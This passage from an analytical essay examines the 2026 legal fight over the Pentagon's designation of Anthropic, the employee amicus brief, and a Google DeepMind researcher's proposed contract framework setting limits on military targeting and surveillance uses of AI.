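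The judges therefore disagree about the government's motive and about whether a supplier becomes a security risk by openly insisting on limits, with no sign of planned sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words described other threats. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20. Meanwhile, the September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Anthropic estimates its lost business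 from the designation at billions of dollars.

The courts had not settled any of this when Google signed in late April. One had blocked one of the two designations, and another had left the second in force, so Google's lawyers could not have promised Pichai that the courts would protect a company that refused the Pentagon's terms.

### The brief from rival laboratories

The employees' brief was an amicus brief, a document in which people who are not parties to a lawsuit give the court their views on the case. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, organized and filed the brief. All the signers acted in a personal capacity and did not represent Google or OpenAI.

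The signers gave the court their technical judgment that even the best AI of the day "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", and they opposed supplying it for mass surveillance of Americans. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes the passage. The signers accepted that such guardrails could be established in various ways, but said that the guardrails "must be in place". They also argued that the designation would harm public debate about AI's risks and weaken American competitiveness. Their support was more credible because they worked for Anthropic's competitors, which stood to gain from its exclusion.

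Like Amodei, the signers objected to autonomous weapons because they considered current AI too unreliable, a weaker position than the pledge Dean had signed in 2018. They did not spell out that their case for guardrails on Claude applied to Gemini too. Google was then negotiating over whether to accept terms without such guardrails.

One signer, Irpan (2026), explained his reasons in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. Like Turner, he worried that AI would remove the need for human labor, which had limited domestic surveillance. He was content with a less efficient government if that protected civil liberties. He also cited a leaked Anthropic memo, according to which the talks collapsed because Anthropic refused to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If the memo is accurate, the dispute centered on the practice that Turner calls untargeted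 profiling.

Irpan did not want fully autonomous weapons to exist, except perhaps to shoot down a missile already in flight. But he thought the Pentagon had every right to leave a contract it disliked. He called what it did next "irrational and way too big of an overreach". A reader could share that objection without accepting either of Anthropic's limits.

Turner signed the brief, persuaded colleagues to sign and, with encouragement from one of the organizers, asked Dean to sign. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he was responsible for 8 of the brief's 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. Press reports confirm that he and Dean signed, but only Turner has described who recruited whom. He blames the low total on haste. Another likely reason is that signing the brief put a person's name in a public court file opposing the government, while his petition to Dean, which about 250 colleagues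 had signed, was internal.

Dean's name drew press attention. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) had his photograph at the top, and Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* called him perhaps the most notable signer. Turner credits Dean with publicly breaking Google management's silence about Anthropic's treatment.

### Whether the brief made the Pentagon more hesitant

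Turner also claims that Google's negotiations with the Pentagon "hit a snag", in part because the brief raised the prospect that Google might back out later. His evidence is a March 18 New York Times story, *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor*, which he excerpts at length.

All the relevant sources in the excerpt are anonymous. Two people familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. A former official said the brief had added to some officials' concerns because the Google signatures reminded them of those protests. The same person said some people in the administration worried that Google could agree to broad use of its AI and then "bow out again".

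The story therefore offers only one former official's word that some officials' attitudes were affected, mainly by Project Maven eight years earlier. That is not enough to support "hit a snag," because nobody in the excerpt says that the talks stalled or that the Pentagon asked for a delay. The headline presents Google as well placed, and Google signed less than six weeks later.

Turner's own contribution is even harder to measure. Protect Democracy would have filed the brief without him, with more than two dozen other signers. Dean might not have signed, though an organizer who encouraged Turner to approach Dean could have found someone else to do it. Turner's milder claim elsewhere in the essay, that he "may have increased the Pentagon's hesitation", is plausible, because the brief probably made some officials a little warier and he probably made it harder to ignore.

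This wariness also may not have helped Turner's cause. A customer who fears that a supplier will withdraw may look elsewhere, as he hoped, or may demand a contract that leaves the supplier less room to object.

### Google files no brief

During the same weeks, Turner sent several memos to Google's legal department suggesting that the company file its own amicus brief. He argued that if Google let the threat against Anthropic stand, the government could use it in every later negotiation with Google, which would have to comply or accept the same label. Anthropic's lawyers made a similar argument in October, when they told the appeals court that its ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

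Google did not file a brief, but Microsoft filed one on March 10. A coalition of technology trade groups that included TechNet also filed one in the California case.

Microsoft had a direct commercial interest because it sold the Pentagon products that used Anthropic's models. In its brief, Microsoft (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had given itself six months to phase out Claude but had given its contractors no time, so they would have to start reviewing and rebuilding their products at once. Microsoft's lawyers added that the government had never publicly taken this step against an American company. They had found only one public designation under related powers, against a foreign firm. They asked the judge for a temporary restraining order so that the parties could negotiate.

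On the underlying dispute, Microsoft opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or in ways that would let "autonomous machines" start a war on their own, and said it believed the government agreed. A rule against machines starting wars is much narrower than a rule against machines choosing whom to kill. The Pentagon could accept the first and still buy almost any autonomous weapon.

Google could have made many of Microsoft's arguments, since it sold computing power to Anthropic and did business with the Pentagon. Turner does not report an answer from the lawyers. Google may not have wanted to oppose the Pentagon in court while negotiating with it, but Microsoft was also a major Pentagon contractor and kept the Pentagon's business after filing its brief. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later named Microsoft and Google among the companies that supported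 the military "for all lawful use cases".

Microsoft's example also shows that a company could defend Anthropic in court in March and still accept the Pentagon's terms afterward. Turner's proposal might therefore have done little for his main aim. A brief from Google would have helped Anthropic and somewhat weakened the threat, but it would not have committed Google to refusing anything.

### The warning memo

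Turner says that as he talked to more of Google's senior managers during March, they kept telling him not to worry. They said Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He does not name or quote these managers, so readers cannot judge how firm the assurances were or how much the managers knew about the negotiations.

Turner thought they were wrong, and he wrote a memo, full of citations, to explain why Google would probably give in. He gives three grounds:

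- Google had complied with the government when much less was at stake, as when it gave ICE the student protester's data.
- It had a large share of government contracts, so it had a lot of business to lose.
- DeepMind's AI principles had, in his words, "disintegrated into noncommittal vagueness", which left no written rule for anyone inside the company to invoke.

He also reviewed the pressures on Google, including its exposure to antitrust cases and what he saw as the current Justice Department's poor record. The government was already suing Google, so it could punish the company without inventing a new designation.

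The missing rule is the most important of these grounds. When Google dropped its bid for the Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, opponents could point to a published list of things that Google would not do, but by 2026 they had only a promise to weigh benefits against risks. The student's case involved one person's account data, so it is weak evidence of how Google would handle a major contract that its chief executive was watching. Google's government business gave it a reason to avoid a fight but also made it harder for the government to replace.

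Turner also had more direct evidence. In February he had told colleagues about press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful" terms for the Pentagon's unclassified work. If those reports were right, the managers were predicting that Google would refuse terms for classified systems that it had already accepted for unclassified ones. The Pentagon's timetable also made their prediction less likely. Hegseth's order gave his officials only until about July 8 to put the clause into every AI contract, which weakened some people's hope that Google would wait out the pressure.

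The managers' view had some precedent, because Google had withdrawn from Maven and from the cloud bid. For the same reason, some Pentagon officials doubted that Google would stay in a deal it had signed. Turner shared the memo "quite a few times" and, as far as he could tell, persuaded none of the senior employees who read it. His prediction proved right when Google signed in late April. The managers may still have honestly reported what they had heard from their superiors.

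### The plan for Dean

If Google's leaders would not refuse on their own, someone had to make agreeing worse for Pichai than refusing. Turner had already settled on Dean, partly because he feared Pichai could break up a coalition by offering its members retention bonuses. In March he extended the plan to other senior Google employees. He says several signaled that they would stand up to Pichai if Dean did so first.

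Because Dean would act first, nobody else had to take the first risk, and Pichai could not buy off supporters who had not yet shown themselves. They would have been open to the same offers once Dean had acted, but Turner expected Dean's influence to be enough without them. He wanted them mainly so that Dean would not feel alone. Turner does not name them or say how many there were, and signaling support is easier than resigning.

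The premise that Pichai badly wanted to keep Dean has some later support. Dean says that when he and three colleagues left that summer to found a startup, Pichai tried over several meetings to change their minds.

Turner thought Dean already accepted the principles at stake. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons and had recently reaffirmed it on X. In the same exchange, he agreed that AI for mass surveillance of Americans was the last thing he wanted. Turner reasoned that if Google signed an "all lawful use" deal, Dean would "logically" have to quit.

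That conclusion goes further than the pledge's text, which leaves open whether signers must quit. A contract that permits a use also doesn't prove that the customer will use the model that way. A signer could sincerely believe that improving a general-purpose model is not "support" for a weapon that somebody else might build with it. Turner's reading is still reasonable, because "support" is a broad word and the Pentagon was insisting on the freedom to use the model this way. But Dean would have had to read the pledge as Turner did before it could influence him.

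Turner also prepared for the plan to work. He imagined Dean telling Pichai that he could not stay if Google signed, and Pichai asking what it would take to keep him. If Dean answered only "don't sign a bad deal," Google could offer a contract that merely looked better. Dean would need exact terms, so Turner used vacation days to write the Framework, his 25-page proposal of contract language and internal oversight. He deliberately read no more than one article about Dean, because he did not want to tailor his arguments to Dean's psychology.

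### The lunch on March 17

Turner and Dean had lunch at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. Turner brought the Framework but says he was ready to drop it if Dean, who knew far more about the company, had a better plan. He proposed that Dean head the Review Body, the internal panel that would judge military contracts under the Framework, but Dean did not take up the idea.

Turner discloses nothing else about the conversation, including whether he directly asked Dean to threaten to resign and, if so, how Dean responded. In his essay, he instead refers readers to Dean's public conduct, citing the posts and the court brief, both of which came before the lunch. Turner says he expected the attempt to fail but thought it was worth making.

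Turner nonetheless writes that he is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise he would expect the signed agreement to contain at least some binding limits. This inference assumes that a threat from Dean would have changed the agreement.

That assumption is doubtful. Dean could have threatened to leave and Pichai could have refused to give way, and the agreement would look the same. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the Framework and argues that Google could then have walked away. If the Pentagon would have rejected any binding limit, a successful threat would have led to no agreement, and an agreement without limits would show only that nobody at Google had stopped it. Turner's inference depends on the Pentagon having been willing to accept modest limits if Google had insisted. He has some reason to believe it was, because he considers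 the terms OpenAI obtained stronger than Google's.

Dean's continued employment is better evidence. Someone who had told Pichai that he would leave if Google signed would have had to resign or back down in late April, and Dean was still at Google when Turner published his account in July. But Dean could also have objected strongly in private without threatening to resign, and that would not have affected the contract or his employment.

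## The proposal's two red lines: human control of force and no untargeted profiling

The Framework, which Turner took to his lunch with Dean, would have barred the government from using Google's AI to carry out attacks without a human decision on each one, or to make judgments about individuals from bulk data. Turner calls these rules Standard 1 and Standard 2.

### How Turner wrote the Framework

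Turner wrote the Framework in mid-March and says he spent dozens of hours stress-testing it. He used a language model to help with the legal wording. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on earlier versions. Turner reports in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that one of them, a leading legal specialist on combining humans and AI in warfare, called the Framework "actually pretty good". He does not name any of these experts, so outsiders cannot give their approval much weight.

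Turner assumed that Google Cloud would push deals through any loophole, that Google's lawyers were unlikely to tighten his wording, and that the Pentagon would not want any terms. It is therefore fair to read his proposal as a determined opposing lawyer would.

The published version refers throughout to "The Company", which could be any seller of both cloud services and AI. The copy that Turner sent to Hassabis in April is not public. The one difference Turner discloses is that the proposal he showed to senior Google employees covered only governments in the Fourteen Eyes, a group of Western countries that share intelligence, while the published text covers all countries. Israel does not belong to the group, so the original would not have applied to Google's sales to the Israeli military.

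Within the United States, the Framework covers every public body with coercive powers, from the armed forces to immigration agencies and local police. It applies only to AI, not to ordinary cloud infrastructure, so ICE could have kept renting servers and storage from Google, a practice Turner had campaigned against in January.

### Standard 1: a person decides on each attack

Under Standard 1, no government may use Google's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets "unless appropriate human control is exercised over each specific engagement decision". An engagement is the use of force against a particular target.

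Turner spends most of the standard explaining "appropriate human control". An identifiable person, legally accountable for the decision, must form an independent judgment about each attack. That person must consider what the target is, how likely the attack is to harm noncombatants, and what the law of war requires. The law's main requirements are distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage). The customer must also name a commander or official with overall responsibility for how the system is used.

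An army could meet those requirements on paper by seating someone at a screen to click "approve". To prevent this, Turner adds that a system fails the standard if its recommendations are too rapid, too numerous or too complex for anyone to evaluate properly.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI system recommends 600 targets a day and three reviewers each work an eight-hour shift. Together they have 1,440 minutes, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each recommendation if nobody takes a break. Turner sets no minimum, so this figure alone does not decide whether the system passes. The Review Body would weigh several factors:

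- **Recommendations per reviewer.** Each person here would handle 200 in a shift.
- **Time relative to complexity.** In 2.4 minutes a reviewer might confirm a tank in open desert, but probably could not work out who is inside an apartment building.
- **Quality of information.** Someone watching live video can judge more than someone who sees a point on a map and a confidence score.
- **Interface design.** The screen might show only the evidence in favor of an attack, or also the evidence against it.
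- **Operational tempo.** If the reviewers work one after another and half the day's recommendations arrive during a two-hour battle, the person on duty has 24 seconds for each.

A fixed minimum review time would be easier to enforce but easier to game, since a reviewer can leave a file open for three minutes without reading it. Turner also did not want Google to dictate procedures to the military. Without a fixed minimum, however, nobody can tell in advance whether 2.4 minutes is enough, and a sales team that wanted the contract would argue that it is.

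Google would instead require the customer to disclose its legal analysis of how it would use the system. Turner compares this to the Pentagon's "Article 36" reviews, named after an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are legal. The United States never ratified that protocol, and the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules, so the comparison is slightly inaccurate, but the error does not change Turner's request.

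Turner defines force as anything intended or likely to cause death, injury, pain, incapacitation or destruction of property, so a police drone that fired rubber bullets at a crowd would need a human decision for each target. The 2018 pledge covered only lethal weapons. Cyberattacks count as force only if they carry a foreseeable risk of physical harm to people.

The list of protected targets includes people, occupied vehicles and buildings, and infrastructure such as power and water plants whose destruction could kill or seriously injure people. It also includes anything else if attacking it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure people outside the fighting. Turner tells the Review Body to treat ambiguous cases as covered, but the text still leaves some targets unclear, such as an empty tank far from any civilians. Destroying the tank counts as force, but it is not on the list, so a lawyer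 could argue that a machine may attack it without a human decision.

Standard 1 also applies when Google's AI only "materially contributes" to selecting targets and directing force at them. This matters because the military often uses AI models through another company's software. Tillipman notes that the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks through the contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System. She cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets there for the American campaign in Iran.

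Google would have to refuse to supply a targeting system if it had "substantial reason to believe" that the system would violate the standard. That includes cases where Google failed to ask questions that the facts would have led a reasonable person to ask. If Google's checks repeatedly found nothing in high-risk work, the Review Body could vote that the checks needed changing.

Turner exempts logistics, planning and communications from Standard 1. Intelligence analysis is also exempt if it supports human targeting decisions and does not replace them.

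Automated defenses may fire on incoming weapons and unmanned vehicles without a human decision each time, but only if these are "actively in flight" toward the people or property being protected. The exemption does not cover the launcher. Read literally, it also excludes an unmanned boat packed with explosives, because a boat is not in flight. A ship's crew might then have to approve each shot in the kind of emergency the exemption is meant for.

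The last exemption, for research and development, is the hardest to reconcile with Turner's own argument. It would let Google help develop an autonomous weapon as long as the work did not involve live use against real targets. The 2018 pledge rules out supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons, so Dean and Hassabis could have followed the Framework exactly and still broken their pledge.

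Standard 1 is nonetheless stricter in principle than the position of the leading AI companies. The companies don't reject autonomous weapons outright but "just think they're not ready yet", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Turner's rule would require a person to decide on each attack, even if the machine were very accurate.

### Comparison with the Pentagon's directive

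The Pentagon's own policy uses similar language. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which was in force when Turner wrote the Framework, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) called the phrase a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. But the Arms Control Association observed that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) considered this a missed opportunity.

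The most important difference is when a person has to exercise judgment. Standard 1 requires a judgment about each target. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as those that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". An officer could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, and then leave it to choose its targets.

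The directive sets out when a weapon needs extra review. Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, have wrongly believed that it bans certain weapons, according to a commentary in Lawfare. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

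The directive is less strict about systems that only recommend targets. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software finds and ranks them. The imaginary system with 600 recommendations a day would therefore not need senior approval. The general requirements on human judgment and testing would still apply if it was part of a weapon system, but the directive has no test of how many targets one person can properly assess. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which is close to Turner's approach of covering AI components in a targeting process.

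| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Standard 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The Pentagon | Google, when it supplies AI to any government body with coercive powers |
| Human role | The design must allow "appropriate levels" of judgment | An accountable person judges each attack |
| Systems that recommend targets | No senior review if an operator selects the targets | Not acceptable if the pace prevents real evaluation |
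| Defensive systems | No senior review for certain supervised defenses against objects, such as missiles or unmanned boats | No human decision needed against weapons and unmanned vehicles in flight toward protected people or assets |
| Way around the rule | The deputy secretary can waive senior review | Google's chief scientist or chief executive can overrule the Review Body with a written explanation |

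The directive also covers fewer agencies than the Framework would have. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not bind the CIA and that no government-wide policy covers law enforcement or border control. The Framework would have applied to the CIA, law enforcement and border control, but only to their use of Google's AI.

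On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, as CSIS reported. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit those risks if the revision made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force.

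Outsiders also have little evidence of how the Pentagon applies the existing rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about this. Under Standard 1, Google would at least have seen the legal analysis for systems that used its AI.

### Standard 2: no judgments about people from bulk data

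Standard 2 addresses the gap in surveillance law that worried Turner in February. It bars Google's AI from using bulk data to produce individual profiles, threat assessments, risk scores or predictions about people the authorities have not already singled out. To single someone out, an agency needs facts about that person that give it a reasonable basis to believe they are involved in something that warrants scrutiny. Known parties to an armed conflict also count as singled out. Approval covering a whole nationality or everyone in a database is not enough, even if the agency has all the names.

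Bulk data means any dataset about "a substantial number of persons", however the agency obtained it. Turner specifically includes purchased location records, financial records, advertising identifiers and social media activity. The rule applies once the data enters a system where Google's AI processes it, even if the agency argues, as Turner anticipates, that it has not "collected" data until an analyst looks at it.

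An agency might also let the AI pick out suspicious people and then cite its output as grounds for investigating them. Turner rules this out by requiring a human to establish facts about an individual from sources independent of the AI's output before sustained AI analysis of that individual begins.

The proposal gives its strongest protection to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and to everyone on American soil. Analyzing any of them individually requires approval for that specific person from an Article III judge (a federal judge with life tenure) or from a judge who oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. A claim of national security does not remove this requirement, which also applies when an agency picks up an American's data by accident while spying on foreigners.

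For everyone else, Turner's proposal lets agencies analyze specific people without a judge's approval if they are subjects of authorized, lawful intelligence or military operations. In all cases, the analysis must be proportionate to the security interest, and nobody may begin it solely because of a person's ethnicity, religion, national origin or political expression. Turner concedes that the moral case against untargeted profiling does not depend on nationality and attributes the weaker protection abroad to "political and legal realities". The proposal still goes further than Anthropic's exception, which covered only Americans.

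Suppose DHS buys a month of phone location records for Minneapolis and asks Gemini to list everyone who attended a protest. Standard 2 forbids this. The records are bulk data even though DHS bought them lawfully, and a list of identifiable people counts as individual output even if the model applied the same statistical method to everyone. DHS has no facts about any particular person except their presence at a political event, and no judge has approved the analysis. DHS could still use the records to estimate the size of the crowd, because that identifies nobody.

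Suppose the FBI suspects a named man of planning a bombing, based on a witness statement and his purchases, and a federal district judge issues an order covering his records. The FBI may then use Gemini to analyze his movements and contacts. If Gemini finds 40 people who were often near him, the FBI may not use it to profile them all. To profile any one of them, the FBI would first need independent facts about that person and a judge's approval.

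### Weak points in the wording

The word "appropriate" sets a weak standard by itself. Google also used it in a statement about "appropriate human oversight" quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) criticizes the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in international debates, as too vague and contentious. "Appropriate" is no clearer, but Turner avoids most of the problem by listing what a decision-maker must do.

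Google cannot observe whether someone has formed an "independent judgment". Transformer cites a source who told The Verge that classifiers, the software a company uses to monitor its model, could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. Google would have to rely on the customer's records and the neutral outside auditor that Turner proposed.

Turner does not define "materially contributes". A model that ranks targets clearly contributes, but one that translates an intercepted phone call might also supply the fact that leads to a strike. The exemption for intelligence analysis adds to the ambiguity, because the Pentagon could describe the system that makes 600 recommendations a day as analysis that supports human decisions, since a person approves each target. Turner's best answer is that a system working too fast for real review has in effect replaced the human decision.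 That answer is convincing, but to apply it, Google would need to know how fast the customer was working.

The conflict-zone exception is too wide. Turner allows AI analysis that helps tell fighters from civilians in areas of active armed conflict, provided the military uses it to spare civilians and not to expand its pool of potential targets. He separately allows AI to identify "previously unknown individuals" in those areas under any authorized military operation. Armies expand their pool of targets by identifying unknown people, so this permission largely cancels the earlier condition.

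Some exception is necessary, because soldiers rarely know their enemies' names. Turner limits the potential harm by requiring a person to decide on any attack and by not letting the AI's identification alone justify further profiling. But Standard 1 covers only force, so it would not stop the military from putting someone on a watch list because of an AI's identification. Turner also leaves "active armed conflict" undefined, so a government that treated drug smuggling as armed conflict could apply the exception to the waters off Venezuela.

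Two exemptions could weaken Standard 2 inside the United States as well. Turner exempts "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes", which sensibly covers work like public health statistics. But DHS could announce a program that scored every visa holder for deportation and argue that immigration enforcement is not intelligence work.

The other exemption covers named individuals under "individualized legal authorization under the laws of the relevant jurisdiction". This is looser than the requirement for a federal judge. ICE officers can sign administrative warrants without a judge, and the agency could argue that these are enough. As written, Standard 2 is therefore weakest against the immigration agencies whose conduct led Turner to start campaigning. But without the exemption, the rule would be too strict for ordinary policing, because state judges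 and the magistrate judges who issue most federal search warrants are not Article III judges. Turner could have solved both problems by accepting warrants from any judge and excluding those signed by officials.

### Criticism of Anthropic's red lines

Turner says he wanted to avoid the weaknesses that legal analysis had found in Anthropic's red lines, but he does not specify those weaknesses when he lists his criteria. Anthropic's public wording, "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", was brief and left room for argument. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, makes the broader point that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

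Tillipman published her analysis of military AI contracts on March 10, just before Turner wrote the Framework. She criticizes the wording of OpenAI's agreement, whose amended terms said the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that, without a definition of domestic surveillance, the parties could argue over whether the ban covers information about Americans produced as a by-product of another task. The short phrase in Anthropic's exceptions could lead to the same argument. Turner avoids it because Standard 2 depends on what the AI produces about a person, whatever the agency intended.

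Tillipman also asks who interprets a restriction. OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which leaves interpretation to the government, while Anthropic reportedly wanted outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself. Turner followed Anthropic's approach. He defined both standards so that the Pentagon could not satisfy them just by finding a use lawful, and he had Google's Review Body interpret them.

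When a model reaches the military through other contractors, Tillipman explains, the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model. Turner would have required these contractors to accept the substance of both standards and to require the same of every subcontractor that received Google's AI.

Better definitions don't help if the customer ignores them. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic told them to stop using it, until a replacement was ready. Turner's proposal responds to this problem by allowing targeting and profiling work only on networks where Google can monitor its AI and switch it off.

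## The proposal's enforcement: deployment limits, a review panel and disclosure

Turner's two standards can protect people only if Google can find out what its customers do with its AI, so most of his *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) deals with enforcement. The proposal would limit the networks on which the AI may run and require the Review Body to tell staff how often executives overrule it.

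### Three deployment tiers

Turner sorts deployments by how much the supplier can see and stop.

| | Where the AI runs | What Google could see and stop | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: company cloud | Google's own data centers | Google monitors use continuously, updates its filters and can suspend service | Any work that meets the two standards |
| Tier 2: connected private cloud | The customer's premises, with a permanent connection to Google | The same, through the connection, with access for Google staff who hold security clearances | The same, if the contract guarantees the connection and the access |
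| Tier 3: air-gapped network | The customer's premises, with no outside connection | Nothing once the model is running | Approved tasks such as translation and maintenance, using narrow models |

In the first two tiers, Google would have to keep the technical ability to suspend any user within 72 hours of having a reasonable basis to suspect a violation. The Chief Scientist and the chief executive would decide whether to use it, after hearing from the Review Body and Google's lawyers. If a sudden cutoff would endanger personnel, the two could block particular functions instead. Even a suspension within 72 hours might come late, because the hypothetical targeting system that recommends 600 targets a day would recommend another 1,800 in that time.

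The rule is firmer in two situations. Turner says Google "will" suspend the relevant AI within 72 hours when an agency uses an ordinary commercial cloud account. A customer that obstructs Google's monitoring would lose the AI within 15 days unless it restored Google's access.

Turner's proposal is strictest for air-gapped networks because Google could not monitor them at all. The customer might also hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could use them to retrain it. The Review Body would therefore keep a list of approved uses, and Google would supply a separate model for each. If engineers derived one from a general model like Gemini, they would have to remove its other abilities. They could do this by unlearning, which trains the model further so that it loses a skill, or by ablation, which disables the internal parts that the skill depends on.

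Turner requires only that recovering those abilities be more trouble than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere. The test is therefore easier to pass when the Pentagon has more suppliers, since it would have little reason to spend months restoring a stripped-down translation tool if another company sold an unrestricted model.

The list of approved uses is a weaker barrier because it includes "planning", and a model that is good at planning military operations would be hard to keep narrow. Licenses would expire after 12 months, but Google could not switch off an air-gapped model and would have to rely on the customer to stop using it.

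### What the tiers would have ruled out

These rules would have kept any general-purpose version of Gemini off air-gapped classified networks, even for translating documents. Turner also ruled out any contract where secrecy rules would prevent Google from monitoring work covered by the standards. Together these limits would have come close to blocking what Hegseth had called for in his January memo. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that classified systems run at security levels that require isolation from commercial cloud infrastructure. He guesses that Google serves the Pentagon from machines inside a secure military cluster with no link back to the company.

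However, a classified network need not be completely out of a supplier's reach. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with OpenAI's own safety systems and cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". If that is accurate, the Pentagon had already accepted an arrangement similar to Turner's first two tiers.

Tillipman thinks these technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement, because they can stop a use as it happens. But she thinks it is unresolved which term prevails when OpenAI's safety systems block something that "any lawful use" permits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

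Anthropic had no comparable control. In April it told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company was defending itself against government lawyers' argument that it might turn off Claude or send it a harmful update during a military operation, as AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reported. The lawyers wrote that the Pentagon "is not required to tolerate the risk".

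Turner would have required Google to keep the kind of switch that Anthropic denied having. A supplier needs one to enforce its rules, but it also greatly strengthens the government's security argument, which the Washington judges who ruled against Anthropic in September took seriously. Turner's allowance for the safety of personnel addresses part of this argument, but two Google executives would still have decided when the allowance applied.

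### The Review Body

The Chief Scientist (Jeff Dean at the time) would have appointed all seven members of the Review Body after consulting other executives. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that handle defense or other public-sector work, and one from outside AI, such as a lawyer who knows the law of war. Turner gave the sales side two seats to make the plan easier for Google Cloud to accept. Those two would have to withdraw from reviewing any contract that their own team or managers had handled.

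Members would serve two-year terms. Turner staggered the first appointments to keep experienced members on the panel, with two serving one year, two serving two years and three serving three years. But the successors to the one-year members would finish their terms in the third year, at the same time as the three members first appointed for three years. The Chief Scientist could then replace five of the seven members at once.

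Turner also tried to protect the panel from subtler pressure. Members would get at least a fifth of their working time for panel work, and Google could not hold their findings against them in decisions on pay or promotion. The panel would have at least four full-time staff, none of whom could also work in defense sales. Any employee in a covered AI unit could report a suspected violation to these staff, anonymously if they wished.

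Only two or three panel members would hold top-secret clearances. Turner wanted the majority to have none, so that secrecy rules could not constrain the whole panel. A cleared member would study the classified details and write an unclassified summary, and all the members would use it to reach a finding. If members doubted the summary, they could vote to send in another cleared person, possibly from outside the company.

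Turner argues that the government would have no authority to classify these summaries because they would be the company's own professional judgments. That is optimistic, because a sentence such as "the reviewers have too little time for each target" might reveal how a secret system works, whoever wrote it, and the writer could lose their clearance or face prosecution. Turner anticipated some of this danger, so under his proposal Google would pay for an outside lawyer, and the member could stay silent if that lawyer confirmed a credible legal risk.

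Executives could still abolish the Review Body, but they would have to give 30 days' written notice, with reasons, to every employee in the units that build, deploy or support the AI in question. The notice would have to disclose any unresolved findings against contracts. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of 2025, when Google removed its weapons ban without mentioning it in the announcement. Management would have to give the same notice to cut the panel's budget, leave a seat empty for more than 30 days or move AI work outside the panel's oversight. If a majority of members concluded that management was obstructing them, and management did not fix the problem within 15 days, they would tell the staff within 24 hours.

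### How a contract would pass through review

Suppose Google Cloud wants to supply Gemini for the system that recommends 600 targets a day to three human reviewers.

1. A research member of the Review Body judges that the contract plausibly falls under Standard 1, so the panel must examine it before Google signs. A logistics contract would go ahead immediately, and the panel would check it within 15 business days.
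2. The panel has ten business days, counted from when it confirms that it has complete documentation. It can take up to ten more by issuing a written hold. If it issues neither a hold nor a finding in time, Google may sign.
3. The panel decides that 2.4 minutes is too little time to judge an attack on an apartment building. It reports a finding of non-compliance to the Chief Scientist within two business days.
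4. The Chief Scientist has two business days to go ahead anyway or pass the finding to the chief executive, who can order changes or go ahead. Nobody else may overrule the panel.
5. The executive who overrules it must write an explanation within 30 days that addresses the specific finding.
6. The panel considers the explanation and votes. A majority can maintain the finding and write a reply.
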